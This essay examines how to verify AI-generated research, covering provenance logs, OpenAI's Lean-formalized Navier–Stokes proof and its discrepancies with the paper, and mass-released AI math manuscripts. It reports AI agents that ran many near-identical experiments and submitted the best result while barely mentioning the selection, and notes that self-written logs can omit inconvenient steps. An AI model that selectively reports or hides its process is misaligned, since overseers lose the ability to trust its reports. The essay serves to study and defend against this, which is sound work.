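A common objection to complete logs is that nobody will read them. At the 15 minutes per paper that Mitchener and colleagues use for an expert, reading the 1,500 papers from one Kosmos run would take 375 hours. Very large files can be a problem even for software. The strict checker timed out on 15 of the 135 submissions because of the size of their result files, and another 16 submissions were too big for the researchers' storage.

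To check one statement, a reader needs only the part of the log that it links to. Checking a random sample of statements gives a fair idea of how accurate the whole report is. If a fifth of the statements are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one error about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The sample has to be random because an author who chose the statements could avoid the weak ones.

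Provenance logs are less useful for checking claims about what did not happen. To check that no other gene had an effect, or that the authors tried only one analysis, a reader has to search the whole log for a counterexample. Software can do some of this searching, for example by counting how many times a training script ran, if the system recorded every run in a consistent format.

### Logs that leave things out

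A more serious problem is that a system that writes its own log can omit whatever is inconvenient. Zhou and Yu record whether a person, a model or a script produced each passage of text. Their record covers every character, but they call it weak evidence because it is self-reported.

As a safeguard, separate software can record every command and model call in a place the agent cannot edit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each data set, but mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. The researchers could see this because they had the agents' full transcripts.

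Another safeguard is to determine independently what the log should cover. Zhou and Yu used a program with fixed rules to pick out the sentences in a manuscript that seemed to make claims. It found 398 such sentences, and 247 of them were not in the claim index. Without this count, a reader who saw evidence for all 167 registered claims might have assumed that the whole manuscript was supported.

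Hashes can also reveal later deletions. If each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who removes or changes an old entry breaks the chain. The last entry is unprotected because no later entry contains its hash. Zhou and Yu found that they could alter a byte at the end of their own chain and still pass both audits, so they added a separate checkpoint to protect the final entry.

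These methods protect only what enters the log. Zhou and Yu acknowledge that if someone pastes text directly into an outside AI model, their system cannot observe it.

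## The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

A reader can use a provenance log to find the evidence for a claim, but must still judge whether the claim follows from that evidence. In mathematics, a program can check this if someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean version of its solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The case is a good test of what a formal proof can replace, because several mathematicians have found the accompanying 166-page paper almost unreadable.

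### How Lean checks a proof

Take a claim from school algebra: if x is a real number and x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. In Lean, the theorem and a proof of it could look like this:

```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
```

1. The first line names the theorem, introduces a real number x and gives the assumption −1 ≤ x the label h.
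2. The second line contains the conclusion. The symbols ":= by" end the statement and begin the proof.
3. The third line factors the polynomial. A tool named "ring", which handles algebraic identities, proves that the two sides are equal.
4. The fourth line replaces the polynomial with its factored form.
5. The last line uses the fact that the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The tool "linarith" derives x + 1 ≥ 0 from h, and "sq_nonneg" is a library theorem that squares are never negative.

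Someone who only wants to know what the theorem asserts can stop after the second line.

Tools such as "ring" search for a proof and output it as a proof term, an expression that spells out every logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows the rules of Lean's logic and that the term proves exactly the stated theorem. A bug in "ring" can't let a false theorem through, because the kernel would reject the faulty term. The reader therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the tools, the author or the AI system that wrote the proof.

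There are two loopholes to look for. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will give a warning but carry on. An author can also declare a new axiom, which could even be the theorem itself. The command "#print axioms" exposes both by listing everything the proof assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms:

- "propext" treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
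- "Classical.choice" picks an element from any collection that has one.
- "Quot.sound" makes equivalent objects equal when mathematicians group them into classes.

A missing step in a Lean proof appears in the theorem's list of axioms as "sorryAx". *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a project that formalizes an older result about the Navier–Stokes equations, reports only the three standard axioms for its four main theorems.

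A reader who distrusts the author's files can also run Comparator, a tool that takes a trusted copy of the statement and checks that the submitted proof establishes it using only permitted axioms. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean files, includes instructions for using Comparator.

### What the theorem asserts

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

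∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an external force. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether it always prevents the speed from growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

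The official problem description, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Under A and B, every smooth starting velocity leads to a smooth solution that lasts forever if there is no external force. Under C and D, no such solution exists for some smooth starting velocity and smooth force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats periodically in space. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. This does not refute A or B, so whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an external force remains open.

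The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* applies to every positive viscosity. In plain words, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion so that:

- the motion stays smooth and inside a bounded region until time t = 1
- the total kinetic energy stays below a finite bound
- the highest speed grows without limit as t approaches 1.

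Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force can be anything, because f can be defined as whatever the left side of the first equation gives for that flow. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that gets narrower, longer in proportion to its width, and faster. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. With h = 0.005, cutting the remaining time by a factor of 100 makes the core 10 times narrower and about 10.2 times faster. The core's volume falls by a factor of about 980, which outweighs the increase in speed, so its kinetic energy falls by a factor of about 9.3.

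The vortex alone would need an unbounded force in the ring where it meets the calmer fluid outside. OpenAI's construction therefore adds small oscillating pulses in this ring. The pulses carry momentum in a pattern that cancels the unbounded part of the force, and further corrections remove the remaining errors.

### How OpenAI produced the two versions

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the search for the proof cost $6 million to $10 million.

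Until recently, formalizing a paper of this length would have taken a team years. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate of 40 hours per page for an undergraduate textbook, or 6,640 hours for 166 pages. Cook supposes that a research page takes 20 times as much work, which brings the total to 132,800 hours, and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between human hours and machine hours, without counting the price of the computing. Even compared with the textbook estimate of 6,640 hours, 17 hours is a very large reduction in R, the one-time cost of restructuring.

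Lean can't resolve the dispute over credit that followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with AI tools, including OpenAI's. They built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors of a breakthrough. Buckmaster told NPR he believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it let on. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. A formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from, so only a provenance log that outsiders trust could help.

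### The definitions somebody has to read

Anyone with a suitable computer can rebuild OpenAI's Lean files with two commands. Somebody still has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on to know that the theorem Lean checked is Fefferman's statement C and not just something similar.

An earlier attempt to formalize the same problem shows why. In January 2026, members of the Lean community examined a version from a public repository of Millennium Prize problems, in a discussion that Freeman (2026) had opened under the title *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. Tomas Skrivan noticed that the repository defined a solution's lifetime as a real number and then required it to be infinite. No real number is infinite, so no solution could qualify, and Mirek Olšák proved this in Lean in a few lines. The repository also let anyone override the default region of space for the fluid.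 Olšák chose an empty region, where the equations hold because there are no points at which to test them. He then gave a short proof that solutions never break down and jokingly presented it as a complete solution of the problem.

OpenAI's theorem asserts that something does not exist, and such a theorem becomes easier to prove if its definitions demand too much of a solution or too little of the data. A reader could check the following points:

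| Part of the statement | What it should require | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity | any positive number | if zero is allowed, the theorem could be about the Euler equations, a different problem |
| Force | smooth at all times, including t = 1 | without this, an author could pick any flow that blows up and compute the force from it |
| Starting velocity | smooth and incompressible | no solution can match a start that compresses the fluid |
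| Solution | smooth and obeying both equations forever | an impossible extra condition rules out every flow, as in the January version |
| Energy | below some finite bound, however large | if the bound is fixed in advance, a strong but harmless force can exceed it |

The reader also has to know Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which assigns default values to expressions that are normally undefined. In Mathlib, 1/0 equals 0, and the derivative of a function is 0 wherever the function isn't differentiable. A definition can therefore look right but behave unexpectedly in the cases that matter.

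All this requires an expert in both fluid equations and Lean, but it should take far less time than working through 166 pages. The length of the proof hardly affects how long the check takes. Anthropic's recent formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but its statement fits on one line. Many people want to know whether the Navier–Stokes theorem is true, and they can all rely on one public audit of the definitions. In the cost inequality, m is large and f is small, which are the best conditions for restructuring.

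Most theorems get less attention than a Millennium problem. In the January discussion, Jason Rute predicted that the Lean community would quickly scrutinize any formal proof of one, but said he worried much more about the minor theorems that nobody examines.

### The state of review

On September 22, NPR reported that few mathematicians believe the proof is wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that, based on this, there seemed to be a consensus that the proof is correct. Mathematicians were still working through the paper itself. When the result came out, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that it would still have to survive further scrutiny.

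The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution as of September 9, according to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* notes that the institute officially lists only one of its seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved. Neither fact is evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize, and OpenAI does not intend to claim one.

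### Where the paper and the Lean proof differ

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean version does not check the argument in the Navier–Stokes paper. They start with the cubic polynomial from the example above. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong prose proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and the assertion is wrong because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof, so anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the prose would have accepted a false argument.

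In the second example, the prose proof showed that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a symmetric matrix A by first changing to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model skipped the change of coordinates and showed that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs work, but Lean checked only the model's.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that such differences arise because AI systems revise a formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the result with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

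They then describe two discrepancies in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

#### Four derivatives or five

One step in the paper takes a smooth periodic function F of two variables, finds the function whose derivative in a fixed direction is F, and bounds that function and its first m derivatives. The paper's bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest results in Lean use m + 5.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. A periodic function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and if m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Reversing the differentiation can multiply this size by up to about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. What remains is about

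(1 + |k|)^(1 + m − (m+4)) = (1 + |k|)^−3.

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the exponent is below −2, so −3 is enough. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets an exponent of −4, which is also enough. Its bound is weaker because it assumes more about F.

Nothing in this comparison suggests that the paper's bound is false. The functions in this step have derivatives of every order, so they always have a fifth extra derivative. The rest of the Lean proof evidently works with the weaker bound. But a mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 bound elsewhere can't cite these Lean results for it.

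#### The pressure bound

The other discrepancy occurs where OpenAI shows that the solution is unique. Without uniqueness, a second flow with the same force might stay smooth forever, and the flow that blows up would not establish statement C. The proof takes two solutions, measures the difference between them inside a region of radius R, and has to control the effect of pressure near the region's edge. The paper bounds this effect by

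(C/R) · [(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)],

and the Lean version by

C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)].

B measures the size of the difference between the two flows, A measures how sharply that difference varies in space, and C is a constant that does not depend on R. Once the factor 1/R is multiplied out, the last terms of the two bounds agree, but the first terms do not, and only the Lean bound involves A. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A but not the reverse, so it can't be used to turn the Lean bound into the paper's.

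The bounds are also proved differently. The paper cites a published theorem about the operation that recovers pressure from velocity. The Lean proof needs only a simpler version of that theorem, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, and compensates with an inequality that involves A. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment before the singularity, while the paper's bound holds at almost every moment.

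Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for both discrepancies, and each answer took about three minutes. Their prompts named the suspect passage and expressed concern about it, which could encourage a model to report a problem. But they also compared the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They chose the two passages themselves, so the examples show that the proofs differ in places but not how often. Based on a preliminary look, they expect to find substantial discrepancies in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations as well.

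### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument depends on phrases such as "the smallest number with this property", which assume that such a number exists.

Suppose a textbook author takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for any number, so proving it is trivial. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so r does not exist and the remark has no meaning to translate.

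Lean may not expose the problem. For example, the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the n in the definition does not exist. A translator could use Mathlib's "sInf", which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The code compiles even though it gives a value to something the original text failed to define.

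A faithful translator would therefore have to decide whether n exists. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Bastounis and colleagues use the known result that, for any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution at n exactly when the program stops on input n. The textbook's n then exists exactly when the program fails to stop on at least one input.

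Deciding this is harder than the halting problem. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not do it by trying the inputs one by one, because the search would never end if the program stops on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method would work either. More complicated definitions give even harder problems, with no upper limit within the hierarchy the researchers use to rank difficulty.

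#### What the theorem means for ordinary texts

The theorem rules out a translator that gives a correct answer for every text, but not one that sometimes gives no answer. Mathlib has another function, "Nat.find", which returns the smallest number with a property only if the author supplies a proof that such a number exists. A translator that used it here would never give a value to a nonexistent n. It would sometimes fail to translate a meaningful text because it could not find the proof, but it could then prompt the author for one. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a trustworthy translator must sometimes give no answer.

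A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often the hard cases occur. Programmers prove that particular programs stop, even though no method works for all programs. Similarly, a careful mathematician who defines a number as the smallest of some kind normally shows that it exists. Many everyday ambiguities, such as whether the natural numbers include zero, are of a different kind, and the author can clear them up in a sentence. The theorem is also not a reason to prefer human translators, since a person who follows a fixed procedure faces the same limit.

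The two discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof don't depend on this theorem. Both formulas in the paper are clear enough to compare with the Lean code, and they differ from it because OpenAI's system was free to prove the result another way.

### A true theorem and an unchecked argument

A strong reply to the critique is that if the final Lean statement faithfully expresses statement C and the kernel accepts the proof, then statement C is true, whatever mistakes the paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

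The disagreement is over which kind of fidelity a formalization should have. Statement fidelity is enough to settle whether the theorem is true. But without argument fidelity, the formal proof may not follow the paper's reasoning, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers. This is accurate if "results" means the final theorems listed in the repository, but it would mislead a reader who takes it to include every lemma, as the m + 4 bound shows.

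The repository's summary of the main theorem describes smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists. The theorem in the paper also specifies that the fluid starts at rest, that the force acts only in a bounded region and that the speed becomes infinite at t = 1. Anyone who wants to rely on these details should check whether the Lean statements include them.

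Statement fidelity can fail badly when nobody outside the project has read the statements. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had checked their faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. According to comments from the Lean community that Bastounis and colleagues quote, one reader looked at a book in which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements and could not find an accurate one. Another found that the successes in an algebraic geometry book were exactly the results Mathlib already contained. These are forum comments about individual books, not an audit of the whole library, but they describe errors in the statements themselves, which a correct proof cannot fix.

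### Correct, but hard to learn from

Many mathematicians wanted to learn more from a solution than that statement C is true. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations could provide new tools for studying complicated flows and lead to better models of turbulence. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas fit together.

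Maynard was one of 25 Fields Medal winners who signed a statement on September 11 about AI companies and mathematics. The statement describes solving problems as a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding, and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that mathematicians were divided, with some excited by the advance. OpenAI has since set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results, but the group will not advise on how fast the company pursues them.

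The proof has still taught mathematicians that they can't prove smoothness for every smooth force, and the paper's opening pages explain the shrinking vortex and its pulses in physical terms. The complaints also date from the first two weeks, and difficult proofs often take years to digest.

Lean does little to speed up this work. It checks every step in the same way, so the formal proof doesn't show which few steps contain the new idea. The paper's argument also differs in places from the one Lean has checked so far. An AI system could translate the Lean proof back into prose, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would then have to check the translation. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could still advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Where the two arguments differ, whoever rewrites the proof will have to decide which one to explain.

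## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the reach of formal checking

Many experts will examine the Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem because the theorem is so famous. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on hundreds of less famous problems at once, and most of these results have no Lean version.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation. On October 6 it published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. There were 722 manuscripts in 372 families. Techno-Science explains that a family can contain several proofs of one result or several consequences of it. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much computation as about three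 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the claims are major. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family had one main result, that would be about 156 results with a Lean version and 216 without. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

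OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

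The second Infobae article appeared in late November and still reported 42% and three withdrawals, though it may have repeated those figures from October. It gave no count of results that outside experts had confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expects acceptance to take time.

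Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Unreported failures change what a p-value means in an experiment, but they don't affect a result with a faithful Lean version, because a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed before it. The failures would still help readers judge the other results. If the model often wrote convincing proofs of false statements, readers would have more reason to doubt each unformalized manuscript.

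### Checking a proof with and without Lean

In August, OpenAI had published a smaller collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof of every result. The document is 249 pages long (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Once the Lean files compile, a reader can check whether the theorems are true by reading only the formal statements and their definitions. OpenAI also took responsibility for the correctness of these proofs.

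Experts still had to check for missing citations, which Lean can't detect. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 shows how hard it can be to review proofs without Lean. Mathematicians set ten research problems that they had already solved, and OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten on February 14. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it reported that at least five had a high chance of being correct and that several others were still under review. OpenAI had first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.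 For some attempts, it had used experts' feedback to ask the model to expand or clarify parts of the proof so they were easier to check.

OpenAI estimated that a university department in the right fields could conceivably solve many of the ten problems in a week. Checking the proofs therefore took about as much calendar time as solving the problems might have, though probably fewer hours of work. At ten proofs a week, checking the 216 unformalized results from October would take about five months. Specialists in different fields could work in parallel, but unlike the First Proof organizers, they would have no known solutions to compare with the manuscripts.

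| Reviewer's question | With a Lean version | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | a computer checks the proof | an expert reads the whole proof |
| Is this the theorem the paper claims? | an expert reads the formal statement and its definitions | an expert reads the statement in the paper |
| Is the result new, and does it credit earlier work? | an expert searches the literature | an expert searches the literature |
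| Why is it true? | an expert reads the prose, which may differ from the Lean proof | an expert reads the prose |

A badly written manuscript therefore does more harm without a Lean version. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the October paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Mathematicians can rely on that theorem while they wait for a better explanation if it has a faithful Lean version, but otherwise they can't even tell whether it is true.

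Lean would have rejected the step with the sign error, and the two manuscripts that relied on that step could not have passed either. The model might then have found a different proof and left the error in the prose, but readers would at least have known that the theorem was true. Alex Townsend of Cornell argues that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

It also helps if someone else writes the formal statement before the AI system starts work. Epoch AI does this in a benchmark of open problems, where a model must prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean. Experts can check each statement once, and the model can't replace it with an easier one. If the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture, though, the model may prove or refute a different claim.

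### What the advisory group asked for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, the independent panel that OpenAI set up after the Navier–Stokes announcement, published its first recommendations in late September. According to IBTimes Australia, it asked AI companies to:

- publish mathematical results promptly, and through established academic channels where possible
- disclose the model, the prompts and the cost of the computing
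- stop using mathematical results to market their models.

Prompt publication matters most for checking, because outsiders can't examine a proof that a company has only announced. In September, OpenAI said its model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not say which ones. Publishing through academic channels would also bring in referees, although referees are already short of time.

The model's name and the prompts matter less for deciding whether a proof is correct, since a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. They would help answer other questions, such as whether a person supplied the main idea or whether the model can produce similar results again. The cost of computing is useful for judging how much progress AI has made, but not for checking a theorem.

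OpenAI followed part of this advice. Business Standard reports that the company published summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, the number of problems attempted, and rules for revising and citing the manuscripts. But it did not publish the prompts or name the model. The requests in these news reports don't include a Lean version, which would save reviewers more time than anything that was requested.

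### 45,000 statements to compare

If Lean code is now easy to produce, OpenAI could formalize the remaining results. Someone would still have to compare each formal statement with the paper, and this work grows with the number of results.

Meta's translation of 26 textbooks shows how quickly the reach of formal checking can grow. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, AutoformBot, in which thousands of AI agents translate definitions and theorems into Lean in an order that respects their dependencies, and share the code as a team of programmers would. An earlier project by some of the same researchers translated a single graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30,000 agents wrote 130,000 lines of Lean for it within a week, at a cost no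 higher than the researchers' estimate of human experts' salaries.

Formalizing the 26 books produced more than 45,000 declarations, the definitions and theorems that make up a Lean library. An expert who took five minutes to compare each one with its textbook would need 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Some declarations are helper lemmas that don't appear in the books and need no comparison, but others would take much longer than five minutes.

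Anthropic says Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone checking the final theorem can ignore them, but people who use a textbook library may build on any definition or theorem in it. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one wrong statement in a shared library could undermine everything that depends on it. Lean would still accept the later theorems, but they might not mean what their names suggest.

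Meta relied mainly on AI judges to compare the statements with the books, and the judges missed many errors that Lean users later found in some of the books. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) proposes a quality audit that checks more than whether Lean accepts the code, but the audit also uses AI judges. In slides from June, Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness and cheating as a next step.

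Experts could also compare a random sample of declarations with the books. If they checked 100 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%. But as many as 1,350 of the 45,000 declarations could still be wrong, and the experts wouldn't know which ones. Anyone who wanted to use a particular theorem would still have to read its statement.

### A procedure for checking fidelity

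In November, Eigner and colleagues proposed a procedure that leaves most of this comparison to AI systems but reserves four decisions for a person. It works as follows:

1. The researcher states the claims and what would count as confirming them. This is the first human decision.
2. The AI system copies the claims word for word and freezes the list, so that nobody can later replace a claim with an easier one.
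3. The system writes a new version of each claim for every tool, such as Lean or a statistics package. It always works from the frozen text, because translating one tool's code for another would also copy any misreading.
4. The system turns each piece of code back into a literal sentence, such as "this code checks the formula for n = 6 only". A person reviews the partial matches and the readings that the system chose for ambiguous claims.
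5. An auditor, which may be another AI system, looks for differences between the claims and the code. It sees the frozen claims, the source and the final code, but not the reasoning of the system that wrote the code.
6. A person decides what to do about each unresolved difference. The options are to try again, accept it with a label, openly change the claim, or stop and list the gaps.
7. A person accepts or rejects the final verdicts and confirms any borderline entries in a record of who contributed what.

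The auditor also runs perturbation tests, which change one assumption, constant or data point at a time and repeat the check. For example, a paper might claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 under the assumption that x ≥ −1. The claim is false without the assumption, because the expression equals −9 at x = −2. If the auditor deletes the assumption and the check still passes, the code must be checking something other than this claim.

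Every claim gets one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided, or not proven. These labels help describe the dispute over the Navier–Stokes formalization. If the final Lean theorem matches the official problem, its verdict would be "proof changed", because the Lean proof takes a different route from the paper. The lemma needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in Lean, so its verdict would be "statement changed".

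#### The two-claim trial

Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two short claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The other was that the largest value of f(x) = xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. Since 0.37 could be exact or rounded, the system tested both readings.

| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | proved | proved, with one step outside the tool | proved |
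| the maximum is exactly 0.37 | refuted | inconclusive | refuted |
| the maximum rounds to 0.37 | proved | inconclusive | proved |

The true maximum of xe^(−x) is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Substituting t = x − 1 into t + 1 ≤ e^t gives x ≤ e^(x−1). Multiplying both sides by e^(−x) gives xe^(−x) ≤ 1/e, with equality at x = 1. MATLAB found the value at x = 1 but couldn't prove that no other value was larger.

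The back-translation also revealed a gap in the MATLAB proof of the first claim. The system had written n as 6k + r and used MATLAB to check the remainders r from 0 to 5. These cases cover every whole number, but the argument for this appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB doesn't check.

The three tools took 91 seconds in total. This is weak evidence of how much time the full procedure would save, because Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on these claims or measure how long a person would take to make the four decisions. The same AI system also wrote the code for all three tools and translated it back, so it could misread a claim the same way three times. A trial on a few dozen of the October manuscripts, with experts independently checking the same statements, would be a better test.

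### A sorting function that returns nothing

Programmers face the same problem when they prove that software is correct. A formal specification states what must be true of a program's output for every permitted input. A proof that the program meets its specification covers all of these inputs, including ones no programmer would think to test.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that each number in the output must be no larger than any number after it. The following Lean code defines a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, and then proves that it meets the specification:

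```
def mySort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The proof is valid because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

The obvious repairs can fail too:

- If the output only has to be the same length as the input, the function can turn 3, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0.
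- If it only has to contain the same values, the function can return 1, 3 and drop the repeated 1.
- If it has to meet both conditions, the function can still return 1, 3, 3.

The specification has to require that each value appear as many times in the output as in the input. Together with the rule about order, this leaves 1, 1, 3 as the only possible answer. The specification still allows the function to take a week to sort a thousand numbers. If the function sorts customer records by date, the specification also doesn't determine the order of two records with the same date.

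Sorting is easy to specify because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. A natural requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that copies the file unchanged also meets it. A specification for a hospital's scheduling software would have to settle which patients take priority, and the programmers may not know the answer.

One way to test a specification is to write deliberately wrong programs and see whether it rejects them. For sorting, these could include a function that returns nothing and one that removes duplicates. This takes much less work than a proof and is useful even if an AI system writes the specification, but it reveals only the mistakes that somebody thought to try.

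### AI systems that write verified code

In 2025, AI systems were much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and a correct specification for 52.3%, but completed a proof for only 4.9%.

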